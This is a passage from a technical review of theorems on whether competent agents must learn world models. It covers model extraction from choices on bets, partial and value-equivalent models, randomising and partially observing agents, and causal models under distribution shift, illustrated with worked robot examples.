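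An auditor who can run this check already knows how often the office answers. Lu and colleagues reply that the reference value could come from a simulator, past records or direct measurement, and that the step that computes the estimate doesn't use it. They present certification as an audit within a trusted test environment and do not claim to reconstruct unknown dynamics. That is a reasonable use, but it gives up the main attraction of extraction, which is the chance to learn from a capable agent about places nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues leave certification without the true value to future work.

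The check also makes part of the result true by construction. If the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices allow, the estimate from those choices must be close to it. A robot that made the right first moves and then failed to meet the goals would still pass. We should therefore expect certified transitions to have smaller errors than uncertified ones, as they did in the experiments.

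Those experiments used ten agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent counted the outcomes of 4,000 random steps and planned optimally using the counts as its model. The agents therefore already had explicit models, so the experiments tested only whether the procedure could recover and grade them. With δ = 0.01, 26% of the tested transitions passed on 25 trials and 3.2% on 400. With δ = 0.15, 53.5% passed on 25 trials and 35% on 400.

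These rates look like the effect of sampling noise. There are 100 state-action pairs, so an agent saw each one about 40 times on average, and a probability of one half estimated from 40 observations has a standard error of about 0.08. On 400 trials with δ = 0.01, an estimate has to fall within about 0.004 of the truth to pass, which would happen about 4% of the time. The certified transitions in this world may be the ones an agent happened to estimate accurately, not the ones it depended on.

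### Behaviour that fits the wrong model

Outside the certified transitions, an observer who assumes competence can be led to a false model. Theorem 3.3 concerns an agent that loses more than a share γ of the best achievable chance on every goal in some set. Lu and colleagues state that one can construct another world in which the same behaviour loses at most δ, where δ is smaller than γ. At least one transition probability in that world differs from the real one by more than

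(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n),

where V is the best achievable chance of success and n is the goal depth.

The mistaken robot's losing bet on more than 4 answers in ten calls illustrates this. The bet gives up about 82% of the best possible chance of winning. An observer who assumes that the robot gives up at most 10%, and who is unsure only of the answering rate, must conclude that the office answers at least 44% of calls. That estimate is at least 0.14 above the true rate. The formula guarantees an error of only about 0.015, so it greatly understates the problem here.

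The proof assumes that there is an alternative world in which the agent's policy is optimal. It shows how far that world must be from the real one without constructing it. The assumption holds for goals that mention only states, because every policy is optimal in a world where actions make no difference. It can fail for goals that name actions. For example, if the goal is "turn left now" and the robot turns right, it fails in every possible world.

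Lu and colleagues do not infer what the agent believes about uncertified transitions, because poor results may come from an inaccurate model or from bad planning with an accurate one.

### Tasks drawn from a distribution

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* relaxes the competence condition in a different way, by letting the agent fail badly on some tasks as long as such tasks are uncommon. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible. A robot arm can pick up a block beside it, for example, but not one across the room. The paper assigns each action an intent, a probability distribution over what the agent expects to happen. The intent is satisfied to degree ζ if it lies within a distance ζ of what actually happens.

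For the theorem, ζ becomes a limit on the agent's shortfall, which is the best achievable chance of completing a task minus the agent's own chance. The agent meets the condition if its shortfall exceeds ζ with probability less than q on a task drawn from those up to a given depth. The paper writes δ for q, which is not the failure rate. Tasks use only affordances, so the resulting model covers only those actions and may make wrong predictions, or none, about gripping blocks from across the room.

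With m trials, the probability that the error in a transition is φ + ε or more is at most ρ^(mε)/(1 − ρ), where

φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (m(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

The quantity φ is the typical scale of the error. The table shows how φ for 100 trials grows as the intended effects differ more from the real ones.

| ζ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.218 | 0.705 |

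The error grows slowly until ζ is close to 1, where the bound becomes useless. A wrong intent therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly unless the agent performs very poorly on most tasks. The share q matters more. With ζ at 0.1, the chance of an error above about 0.105 is at most 3% if q is 5%. If q is 20%, the chance of an error above about 0.26 is at most 6%, and if q is 50%, there is no guarantee.

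The shortfall is a difference, whereas the failure rate is a proportion, so the condition is much weaker for unlikely goals. If even the best agent achieves a goal only once in a thousand attempts, an agent that never achieves it has a shortfall of only 0.001. The agent's model therefore need not include rare events, such as the mistaken radio call that reaches the fire station.

The proof uses the same bets as before but allows for some wrong answers. Suppose the robot should switch from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 5, but it also wrongly answers "at most" at r = 2. The outsider picks the switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers, which is still 5. The estimate is wrong only if many wrong answers favor the same wrong switching point.

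This step assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, but failures caused by a wrong model are not. Suppose the office answers 30% of calls, the robot believes 35%, and the outsider asks about every r in a thousand calls. The robot makes the wrong bet only for values of r between 300 and 349, which is 5% of the questions. With q at 5% and ζ at 0.1, by the theorem, the chance of an error above 0.04 would be less than one in a million, yet the robot's answers consistently indicate 0.35, an error of 0.05. The wrong bets all err in the same direction because they come from the same false belief.

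### Search with a language model

The same paper tests whether partial models help a robot plan. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move 3, 5 or 7 blocks on a table close together. A language model predicted, in text, the state that would follow each action, and a search procedure used these predictions to look for rewarding states. In the "full model" condition, the search could try any action. In the "partial model" condition, the language model first listed the actions it judged possible. Its instructions included rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A third condition, run with 3 blocks, instead used a correct list generated by a program.

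The results for 3 blocks, averaged over four runs, were as follows.

| Condition | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | More than 4 (the limit) | 40 | More than 10 (the limit) |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model, correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model found rewards that the full model missed, but it made slightly more calls to the language model because listing the actions also takes calls. With 5 blocks, the reward in the test environment was 1.56 for the partial model and 0.79 for the full one. With 7 blocks, the rewards were 0.21 and −0.84, respectively, with a standard deviation of 0.62 for the partial model. Four runs are too few to measure the size of these gains with confidence.

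A shorter list of actions reduces the number of attempts a search needs. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions, random search among 20 possible actions takes about 3.2 million attempts, and among 4 it takes about 1,000. But if the list of 4 omits an action that the task needs, the search never succeeds. The paper therefore adds a small chance of trying an unlisted action, and proves that an adaptive version needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many samples as the best fixed mixture, where L is the length of the sequence. For five actions, that limit is about 35 times as many. In a separate test, a search that used a perfect simulator but an inaccurate list of possible actions also failed badly.

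The experiments show that an agent can plan better with predictions about fewer actions, which makes it plausible that a capable agent would get by with a partial model. They don't test the theorem, because nobody extracted a model from a competent agent's choices and the restriction to possible actions came from a prompt.

### Models that preserve only values

A model can also be incomplete because it doesn't distinguish between some of the outcomes it covers. In reinforcement learning, a model is value equivalent to an environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions if predicting one step with the model gives the same expected value as taking one step in the environment. The model's individual probabilities can be wrong as long as the errors cancel in those expected values. If the set includes the policies an agent is comparing and their value functions, the model evaluates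 those policies correctly.

Suppose replacing a fuse leaves a machine running at full speed with probability 0.3, at half speed with probability 0.4, and dead with probability 0.3. Full speed is worth 1 to the owner, half speed 0.5 and a dead machine 0, so the repair is worth 0.5 on average. A model in which the machine always runs at half speed after the repair gives the same average. It is therefore just as good for estimating the repair's average value, even though its probability for half speed is off by 0.6.

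The owner then takes a job for which half speed is useless. The repair is now worth 0.3, but its value under the model is 0, so one extra job exposes the error. To value the repair correctly for both jobs, the model must use probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, because the two values and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determine all three. In general, an action with N possible next states needs N − 1 suitably different value functions to fix its probabilities. In a world with 20 states that is 19 per action, so a robot with only a few jobs may value its actions correctly and still have a wrong model of what they do.

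This is a second reason limited competence implies less than a full model. Lu and colleagues allow an agent to be wrong about transitions it doesn't rely on, but a value-equivalent model can be wrong even about transitions the agent uses regularly. The bets avoid this problem because each one concerns a single next state, so a robot that thought full speed never happened would lose them.

### Training on a narrow set of jobs

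Ordinary jobs rarely resemble the bets. If a maintenance robot has learned only to get machines running by choosing between the fuse and the breaker, its choices reveal only which of the two is more reliable, as a myopic agent's would. The specialist in Lu and colleagues' theorem is good at a whole series of bets on one transition, which is a much stronger condition than being good at a job that uses the transition.

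An agent's success is even weaker evidence of what it knows about situations it rarely meets. As before, the robot's panel opens with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams, the fuse works with probability 0.8 and the engineer's door with probability 0.6. Suppose its owners let it fetch the engineer only for a jammed panel, and each job allows one try at the fuse or the door. The best robot succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. Another robot believes that hitting a jammed panel with a hammer will open it, which never works. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, within 8% of the best. If panels jammed only once in a hundred jobs, the gap would be less than 1%.

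More generally, if a situation arises in a share w of the training jobs, being completely wrong about it lowers average success by at most w. An agent whose average score is within 0.05 of the best can therefore be completely wrong about a situation that arises in fewer than one job in twenty. The hammering robot never succeeds when its owner asks it to deal with a panel that has already jammed, while the best robot succeeds 60% of the time. This failure would violate a guarantee over all goals, because one of those goals is to deal with a jammed panel.

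The training signal may also be too weak to correct such errors, because the robot rarely meets the cases that would expose them and loses little when it does. As the robot gets better at avoiding trouble on its usual path, it meets these cases even less often.

Lu and colleagues give the clearest example of an agent failing outside the part of its environment it knows. They put an agent in a maze of 625 cells, with a model it had built from 30,000 random steps, and tested its transitions for certification with δ = 0.1 and 100 trials. They then placed a key and a door where the transitions had passed, and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When its task was to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops. An agent can therefore look skilled or lost in the same maze, depending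 on the task. But the experimenters chose the locations after seeing which transitions had passed, and they reported typical routes without success rates, so the experiment illustrates their account more than it tests it. The agent's gaps also came from limited exploration, not from training on a few tasks.

Nayebi, whose theorem uses average performance over the diagnostic bets, makes the general point that the only distinctions tasks can force an agent to make are the ones they test. An agent trained on a handful of goals may still learn more of the dynamics than those goals require.

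Lu and colleagues suggest training agents hardest on suspected bottlenecks, the steps that most successful routes pass through, and testing each with bets until it qualifies. This would improve the model in the places that matter for the known tasks. It would do little for the hammering robot, whose false belief is about a situation that hardly affects its present job and becomes a bottleneck only when the owner gives it a new job.

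## Whether the result holds under randomness, hidden states and uneven competence

Besides excluding specialised agents, the theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent always answers the same question in the same way, sees the full state, and stays within a set failure rate on every goal. Many standard training methods produce agents that randomise, most robots see only part of their surroundings, and every real agent fails completely at something. Cifuentes and Nayebi drop these assumptions, separately and in combination. Some version of the result holds each time, but the recovered model becomes less precise or the test of competence becomes more artificial.

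### Agents that randomise

The original proof treats the robot's first move as a commitment to one side of a bet. A robot that turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 doesn't commit to either side, so the outsider has to learn these probabilities, either by reading them from the policy or by repeating the question. Distinguishing a robot that favors left 60 to 40 from one that favors right 60 to 40 takes several dozen repetitions.

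Cifuentes looks for the point where the robot's preference changes. Let F be the chance of at most r answers. If the robot bets on "at most r" with probability q, its chance of success is at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F). Because its failure rate is δ, this must be at least 1 − δ times the better bet's chance. The robot must therefore favour the better bet whenever that bet's chance exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)).

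With δ = 0.2 this margin is 0.125. In the wager on ten radio calls, where P is 0.3, "at most 3" has a chance of 0.650, so the robot must favour it. "More than 2" has a chance of 0.617, which is just inside the margin, so at r = 2 the robot may favour either side. Its preference can therefore change at 2 or 3, whereas a deterministic robot with the same failure rate must switch at 3.

For m trials, Cifuentes proves that

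|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The table compares this with the original bound for P = 0.3 and a hundred trials.

| δ | Bound if the agent may randomise | Bound if the agent is deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| 0.49 | 0.165 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.145 |

Even for a perfect agent, the new bound shrinks only as 1/√m, while the sharper bound for nearly optimal deterministic agents shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. Most of this difference comes from the proof. A perfect agent randomises only between equally good bets, so its preference still changes within a step of the median. For a small positive δ, the preference of an agent that randomises can change about twice as far from the median as a deterministic agent's, so the normal approximation behind the sharper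 bound gives an error about twice as large.

The limit at δ = 0.5 is more serious. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every bet, then plays out its chosen side perfectly, wins half the time. The best possible chance of winning is at most 1, so this robot always achieves at least half of it, even though its choices contain no information about P. Cifuentes attributes the limit to the proof's use of goals with only two sides. Goals with more alternatives would expose such a robot, since it would choose the right one of twenty only about one time in twenty.

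But no set of goals would remove the limit. Suppose the robot has narrowed the office's answering rate to either 0.3 or 0.9. At the start of each task it tosses a coin to pick one of these rates, then acts perfectly for that rate. On every possible goal, it achieves at least half of the best chance in both worlds. It also behaves identically in both, so nobody can tell from its choices which world it is in. At δ = 0.5 the outsider can therefore no longer recover the true model, although the agent may know a great deal, as this robot must to have only two candidates left.

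### Fewer kinds of goal

Competence on every goal up to some depth is a huge demand, even in a very small world. Two states and two actions give four state-action pairs and 16 sets of pairs. A sub-goal combines one of these sets with one of three timings (now, next or eventually), which makes 48 sub-goals and 2,304 sequences of two. An either-or goal can join any collection of these sequences, so there are 2^2304 collections, a number with 694 digits. Limiting each goal to at most two sequences leaves about 2.7 million.

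For |S| states and |A| actions, Cifuentes finds that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth n, as 2^(2^(n|S||A|)), but only singly exponentially, as 2^(2n|S||A|), for goals with two alternatives. Even this smaller set is too large to test in full, since a world with 20 states and 5 actions already gives 2^600 goals at depth three. Limiting goals to two alternatives is more useful in practice because it keeps each goal short enough to write down.

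Cifuentes's fourth theorem shows that these simpler goals, which come from the simpler method of Richens and colleagues, are enough. Each goal offers a choice between r answered calls in a row and m unanswered ones. An optimal robot's choice shows whether ln(1 − P)/ln P is above or below r/m. In the earlier example with m = 10, the robot switched at r = 3, so ln(1 − P)/ln P must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and P between about 0.245 and 0.302. This range is narrower than the one from the wager on ten calls, which has the same depth.

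The error in P shrinks as (log m)/m in general. The logarithm comes from rare events, for which a small error in the ratio becomes a larger error in P. When P is neither small nor close to 1, the error shrinks roughly as 1/m. Cifuentes also covers agents with δ below one half, but this needs goals about three times as deep. These agents' mistakes add only about |ln(1 − δ)|/m to the error in the ratio. The theorem applies only to deterministic agents.

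The drawback of the simpler goals is that even the best agent hardly ever achieves them. At P = 0.3 the chance of ten unanswered calls in a row is 0.028, and the chance of a hundred is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody could tell by watching whether a robot succeeds at 90% of the best possible rate on such a goal, and training that rewards success would almost never reward it. By contrast, the better side of the original wager wins at least about half the time. Cifuentes therefore requires competence on fewer goals, but that competence is almost impossible to verify in practice.

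### Competence on average

Nayebi allows an agent to fail on some goals as long as its average failure rate, which Nayebi calls regret, is low. The argument starts from a single bet. Suppose one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the agent chooses the less likely side with probability w. Its chance of winning is then 0.8 − 0.6w, which falls short of the best possible 0.8 by a fraction 0.75w. If its failure rate on this bet is at most 0.03, it therefore chooses the less likely side with probability at most 0.04.

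If the better side wins with probability ½ + γ and a robot puts weight w on the wrong side, its failure rate is w × 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The table gives the largest possible w when the failure rate is 0.03.

| Chance that the better side wins | Failure rate | Largest weight on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04w | 0.77 |
| 0.55 | 0.18w | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.75w | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.99w | 0.03 |

From a low failure rate, we can infer little about how the robot chooses on bets that are close to even, but a lot about how it chooses on clear ones. In the wager on answered calls, the near-even bets are those with r near mP, and their share of all bets shrinks as m grows. The outsider adds up, over all values of r, the probability that the robot bets on "more than r". For an optimal robot, this sum is the median number of answered calls, so dividing it by m gives an estimate of P, up to a small correction.

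Nayebi's Theorem 1 makes this precise. The average runs over every state, action, next state and value of r, all with equal weight. Let δ̄ be the average failure rate. If we count bets as clear when the better side wins with probability at least 0.8, the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most

2/√m + 1.33 δ̄ + a term of order 1/m.

Other definitions of "clear" trade the first term off against the second. The second term does not shrink as the goals get longer, and a better proof could not remove it. The robot that believed the office answered 35% of its calls, when the true rate was 30%, bet wrongly on 5% of the questions. Its average failure rate is therefore about 0.05, the same as its error, however many calls the bets involve. The original guarantee covers every goal, so that false belief would violate it once the goals were long enough.

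Averaging also lets a robot achieve a low failure rate while ignoring the question. A robot that always bets "at most r" is wrong only when r is below about mP, which is a share P of the questions. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in a world with 20 states they average 0.05, and the robot's average failure rate is about the same. The model extracted from it gives every transition a probability of zero. An average failure rate is therefore evidence of a model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. In the results on hidden states, Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring each side of the bets to be clearly right a certain share of the time.

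### A single reward

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent has one fixed goal, the opposite extreme from competence at all goals. The agent collects a reward that depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. If an observer knows the reward and initially treats every transition function as equally likely, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly N log₂ M bits of information about the environment, where N is the number of states and M the number of actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits.

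The proof relies on swapping actions. Suppose policy A is optimal in some world. In each state where A and another policy B choose differently, we swap the outcome probabilities of the two chosen actions. B now has exactly the effects that A had originally, so B is optimal in the altered world. The swap turns the set of worlds where A is optimal into a set of the same size where B is optimal. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds, and ties make up a share of zero. There are Mᴺ policies, so learning which one is optimal leaves the outsider with 1/Mᴺ of the possible worlds.

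For the world with 20 states, this rules out all but one in 95 trillion of the possible transition functions. But the transition function contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. The policy mostly reveals which action is best in each state for this reward, which isn't enough for an outsider to plan for a different reward. A list of 20 choices among 5 actions can hold at most about 46 bits, so the result shows that an optimal policy uses the list's full capacity.

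The figure depends on what the outsider believes beforehand. Harwood and colleagues can ignore Thobani's golf course, where every stroke sinks the ball, because worlds like it have a share of zero. Someone who suspects that the environment is forgiving in this way learns less from the policy. Harwood and colleagues' result extends to any initial beliefs that treat the actions alike, but they leave to later work suboptimal agents and agents that randomise, have memory or cannot see the full state.

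### Goals about states the agent cannot see

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only fully observed environments, which they name as a limitation. Cifuentes removes this restriction and obtains the same error bound as for agents that randomise. The agent receives signals that may depend only loosely on the state. Cifuentes's theorem even covers a robot in complete darkness, for which every state produces the same signal.

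This is possible because the robot can place the bets well without seeing. Suppose it turns left or right to choose its side of the bet, then acts at random. Every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so it will eventually make all ten calls at the radio. It is as likely to get at most r answers as a robot that can see. The robot needs to know only the answering rate, which it uses to choose its first move.

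Acting randomly can help an agent that cannot see the full state. If two rooms look identical but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a robot with no memory that always turns the same way can get stuck forever, while one that tosses a coin each time gets out. Cifuentes therefore extends the theorem to randomising agents before extending it to hidden states.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and gives its main conditions. The goals refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to the robot's signals, and those signals were all the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The agent therefore doesn't need to see the full state, but somebody has to be able to define success in terms of states the agent may never see. The theorem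 doesn't show how a robot in the dark could learn the answering rate. The robot could not learn the rate by listening for answers, so its designer would have to supply it or tell the robot afterwards which goals it had met.

The other condition is that there is no penalty for delay. Suppose the robot has five actions, and reaching the radio takes ten correct moves in a row, with any mistake sending it back to the start. It would need about 12 million random moves to get there. With even a slight penalty for delay, acting at random would no longer be the best strategy, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might then be false.

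### Predicting what the agent will see

Nayebi states goals in terms of observations instead. After some history of actions and readings, the outsider chooses a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the lamp comes on within three steps". The robot bets for or against the event, and the actions take place regardless of the bet. Nayebi calls the actions and the event together a test. An agent that predicts the outcomes of enough tests has a predictive model of what it will see, though not necessarily of the hidden states behind the readings.

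Theorem 2 applies the arithmetic of the single bet to these tests. A bet is clear if its better side wins at least 80% of the time. If the average failure rate is 0.03, the weight on the wrong side of clear bets is at most 0.04 when averaged over all bets. If half of all bets are clear, the average among the clear ones is at most 0.08. The agent must therefore have some internal means of getting most clear predictions right.

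A critic could say that this is true almost by definition, because an agent that predicts well must be able to predict. The robot in these tests doesn't choose its actions. Nayebi answers that the bet is harmless, since any agent could commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before acting. This shows that any agent could make such bets, but not that it must win them to succeed at ordinary jobs. The theorem is useful mainly because it puts a number on the claim.

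Proposition 1 gives the example behind Nayebi's result that even-odds bets need not reveal the probabilities. The example has four hidden states and amounts to the following. A machine behind a locked door is either permanently running or permanently dead. The probability that it is running is 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in the other. From the next step onwards, a lamp shows whether the machine is running, whatever the robot does. The robot's best bets are the same in both worlds, even though the probabilities differ. It should bet on any event that includes the lamp showing "running" throughout, and against any other event.

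In the fully visible workshop, repeated trials took the place of the urn. They are impossible here because the machine's condition was settled once, before the robot arrived. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav restore repetition by assuming that the environment can be reset, so that the same history can occur again. They conclude that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Resets that only approximately recreate the situation add a small, bounded error and greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

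### Bets against known odds

Nayebi's own solution, Theorem 3, uses lotteries like the urn beside the radio, whose known odds λ take K evenly spaced values. The estimate of the event's probability is the robot's probability of preferring the event to the lottery, averaged over the K lotteries. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal robot prefers the event to six of them if the machine is running with probability 0.6, and to nine if the probability is 0.9.

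If the average failure rate over all these questions is δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries (K = 10) and a perfect robot, the typical error is at most 0.05. If δ̄ is 0.03, the limit rises to 0.25, which is half the distance between an even chance and certainty.

The bound is weak because errors of judgement have little effect on the agent's success in these bets. A robot that thinks the probability is 0.7 when it is really 0.6 chooses wrongly only for lotteries between those values, and each time it accepts only a slightly worse chance. Its average failure rate is less than 1%. In the wager on a large number of calls, an error of 0.1 would produce an average failure rate of about 10%. Lotteries can recover probabilities when the agent cannot repeat a situation, but the agent has to be much closer to perfect for the same precision.

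The procedure in Theorem 3 recovers one prediction at a time. The procedure in Theorem 4 recovers a rule for updating predictions, under the further assumption that the probabilities of all tests can be calculated by linear equations from those of a finite set of core tests. If there are d core tests, the outsider uses lotteries to estimate, after each of d different histories, the probability of each core test and the probability of each possible next reading followed by each core test. Solving the linear equations then gives a matrix for every combination of action and reading. These matrices serve as the transition function for an agent that sees only readings.

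The solution is stable only if the estimates are very accurate. With 10 core tests, 5 actions and 20 possible readings, the theorem's condition can hold only if the average failure rate is below about 0.00012, even with the most favourable histories. Nayebi suggests that the approach suits restricted tasks that have a finite set of steps and can be reset, and recommends recovering individual predictions in open-ended settings.

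### What the agent must remember

When an agent can't see the full state, it may have to remember what happened earlier. Suppose the maintenance robot sees a machine with its panel shut. The machine will start with probability 0.8 if the robot replaced the fuse this morning and 0.2 if it did not, but the panel looks the same either way.

A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must have the same probability, q, of betting that the machine will start. Its failure rate is 0.75(1 − q) if it replaced the fuse and 0.75q if it did not, so the average is 0.375 for any value of q. Theorem 5 generalises this calculation. If the average failure rate over pairs of such histories is 0.03, the robot can confuse two histories that call for opposite bets, each at least as clear as these, in at most 8% of the evaluation.

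Like Wentworth's argument without its last step, Theorem 5 sets a minimum on what the agent must distinguish but no maximum, so a robot that kept a complete log of its readings would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to distinguish histories that call for the same bet with different confidence. A robot that bets only at even odds, for example, may treat probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 alike.

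### Assumptions that remain

All of these proofs assume a finite world, and even then the number of states and transitions grows quickly. A robot with 30 on/off sensors has about a billion possible readings and more than 10¹⁸ transitions between them for each action. If a quantity such as temperature varies continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so an outsider would have to ask about ranges of values and would recover a model no finer than those ranges.

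The proofs that count repeated trials also assume that the environment doesn't change. Suppose the office answers 20% of the first five calls and 40% of the next five. An optimal robot that knows this still switches its bet at 3, as it would for a steady 30%, so the outsider would record a rate that is wrong for every call. Nayebi's bets on readings avoid this problem because each concerns a single prediction after a particular history. They also don't require every state to be reachable from every other, since nobody has to return to the same place. For example, the machine behind the door never changes its condition, which the original theorem would not allow.

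The agent and the outsider must also mean the same thing by a goal. Suppose a person answers 30% of the robot's calls and voicemail picks up another 20%. If the robot counts voicemail as an answer and the outsider does not, an otherwise perfect robot will switch its bet at the point that fits a 50% answer rate, just like the robot with a false belief about the office.

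## What adapting to changed environments adds

The theorems so far vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. In an earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the objective fixed and vary the environment. They prove that if an agent keeps doing well under a wide enough range of changes, its choices are enough to work out which things in the environment cause which, and how strongly. They present this as a more precise version of Conant and Ashby's claim about regulators.

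### Causes and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the mechanisms that determine the other variables unchanged.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two workshops each have a machine that is hot on half of all days, and its fuse is blown on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days. In the heat-first workshop, heat blows the fuse. In the fuse-first workshop, the fuse blows for unrelated reasons, which stops the cooling fan and makes the machine overheat. Records of ordinary days look identical in both workshops, so the difference shows only when somebody intervenes.

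| What someone does to the machine | Chance of a blown fuse, heat-first | Chance of a blown fuse, fuse-first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heats it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cools it | 0.2 | 0.5 |

### What the causal theorem assumes

The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result. Suppose the maintenance robot must decide, before seeing the machine, whether to pack a spare fuse or call the engineer. Packing the fuse has utility 1 if the old one has blown and 0 otherwise, and calling the engineer has utility 0.3 either way. So the robot should pack the fuse whenever the probability that the old one has blown is above 0.3.

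Richens and Everitt make two assumptions about the task. First, the decision must not influence anything else that affects the utility. Packing a fuse meets this condition because it doesn't change the state of the machine, but most control problems don't, because the agent acts in order to change its environment. Second, the best decision must depend on the environment, which excludes Thobani's golf course, where one stroke always works.

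The shifts are what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable. Examples are setting the machine to "hot" or swapping "hot" and "cool". A rule such as "cool the machine if its fuse has blown" is not local. In the heat-first workshop it would make heat and the fuse cause each other, so using it would require already knowing the causal direction between them. The shifts also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and changes that hide some of the agent's inputs.

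For every such shift σ, someone tells the agent what the shift is, and the agent's expected utility must satisfy

E[U] ≥ E[U of the best policy under σ] − δ.

Here δ is a difference in utility, not the proportion that defines the failure rate in the theorems about goals.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's policies determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable from which a chain of arrows leads to the utility. The recovered model is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

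### Reading a cause off a switch

An outsider who wants to know whether heat blows fuses can ask the robot about a mixture. With probability q a colleague will heat the machine before the robot arrives, and otherwise the colleague will fit a new fuse. At q = 0 the robot should call the engineer, because the fuse is certainly intact. At q = 1 in the heat-first workshop it should pack the fuse. In between, the advantage of packing the fuse is

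q(0.8 − 0.3) + (1 − q)(0 − 0.3),

which is a straight line in q and crosses zero at q = 0.375. The outsider raises q until the robot's decision flips, then divides 0.3 by that value of q to get 0.8, the chance that a heated machine has a blown fuse. In the fuse-first workshop the decision flips at q = 0.6, which gives 0.5. (The simplified proof in the paper's appendix puts the two decisions on the wrong sides of the flip, but the full proof has them right.)

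In the heat-first workshop, a cooled machine has a blown fuse only 20% of the time, so the robot calls the engineer whether the colleague cools the machine or fits a new fuse, and no mixture of the two changes its decision. To measure the effect of cooling, the outsider instead mixes it with deliberately blowing the fuse. The robot's decision now switches at q = 0.875, which implies that the probability of a blown fuse after cooling is 0.2. Heating gives a different probability, so heat must influence the fuse. In the fuse-first workshop, both probabilities are 0.5, so heat does not influence the fuse.

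The outsider can then work upstream one variable at a time. Suppose a shut window sometimes makes the machine hot in the heat-first workshop. The outsider asks about a mixture of shutting the window and fitting a new fuse, and the robot switches at q = 0.5, so a shut window leads to a blown fuse with probability 0.6. If r is the chance that a shut window makes the machine hot, then 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.6, so the outsider can work out that r is two thirds without measuring the temperature. The full proof repeats this step back along every chain of causes, holding the variables off the chain fixed.

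Like the myopic agents, the robot here makes a single decision with immediate results. The myopic agents' choices reveal only a ranking, but the robot's choice reveals probabilities because the outsider knows q, which plays the same role as the urn's known odds.

This also explains why the theorem needs small losses. With δ = 0.05, a robot in the heat-first workshop may switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the outsider's estimate of 0.8 may fall anywhere between 0.69 and 0.96. With δ = 0.3, the robot could pack the fuse every time without having learned anything about heat. The task has only one decision, so the outsider cannot compensate by lengthening it, as an extractor can by using longer goals. Richens and Everitt's procedure draws an arrow only when the ranges of possible error don't overlap, so it never draws a false arrow but may miss a true one whose effect is small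 relative to δ.

They tried a simplified version on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Their simulated agent picked at random between its two decisions whenever δ allowed either. When δ was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation computed the agent's choices from the true model, so it tests the procedure but doesn't show what training produces.

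### Exceptions and omissions

"Almost all" leaves out tasks in which some variable affects the utility but never the choice. Suppose the robot's owner also values a tidy workshop, and values it equally whether the robot packs a fuse or calls the engineer. The robot can ignore tidiness and still be optimal under every shift. Richens and Everitt set such cases aside because they require exact equalities, which have probability zero if the numbers in a task come from any smooth distribution. But real objectives aren't drawn from a smooth distribution, and most of them include things that matter equally whatever the agent does.

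The outsider's list of variables must also include every common cause. Suppose a power surge both heats the machine and blows the fuse, but heating the machine directly doesn't affect the fuse, and blowing the fuse directly doesn't affect the temperature. An outsider who left the surge off the list would conclude that heat and blown fuses are unrelated, even though they occur together. Richens and Everitt point out that a complete list always exists, but the agent then has to cope with shifts in every variable on it, including variables that neither it nor the outsider can observe.

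### New goals and new environments

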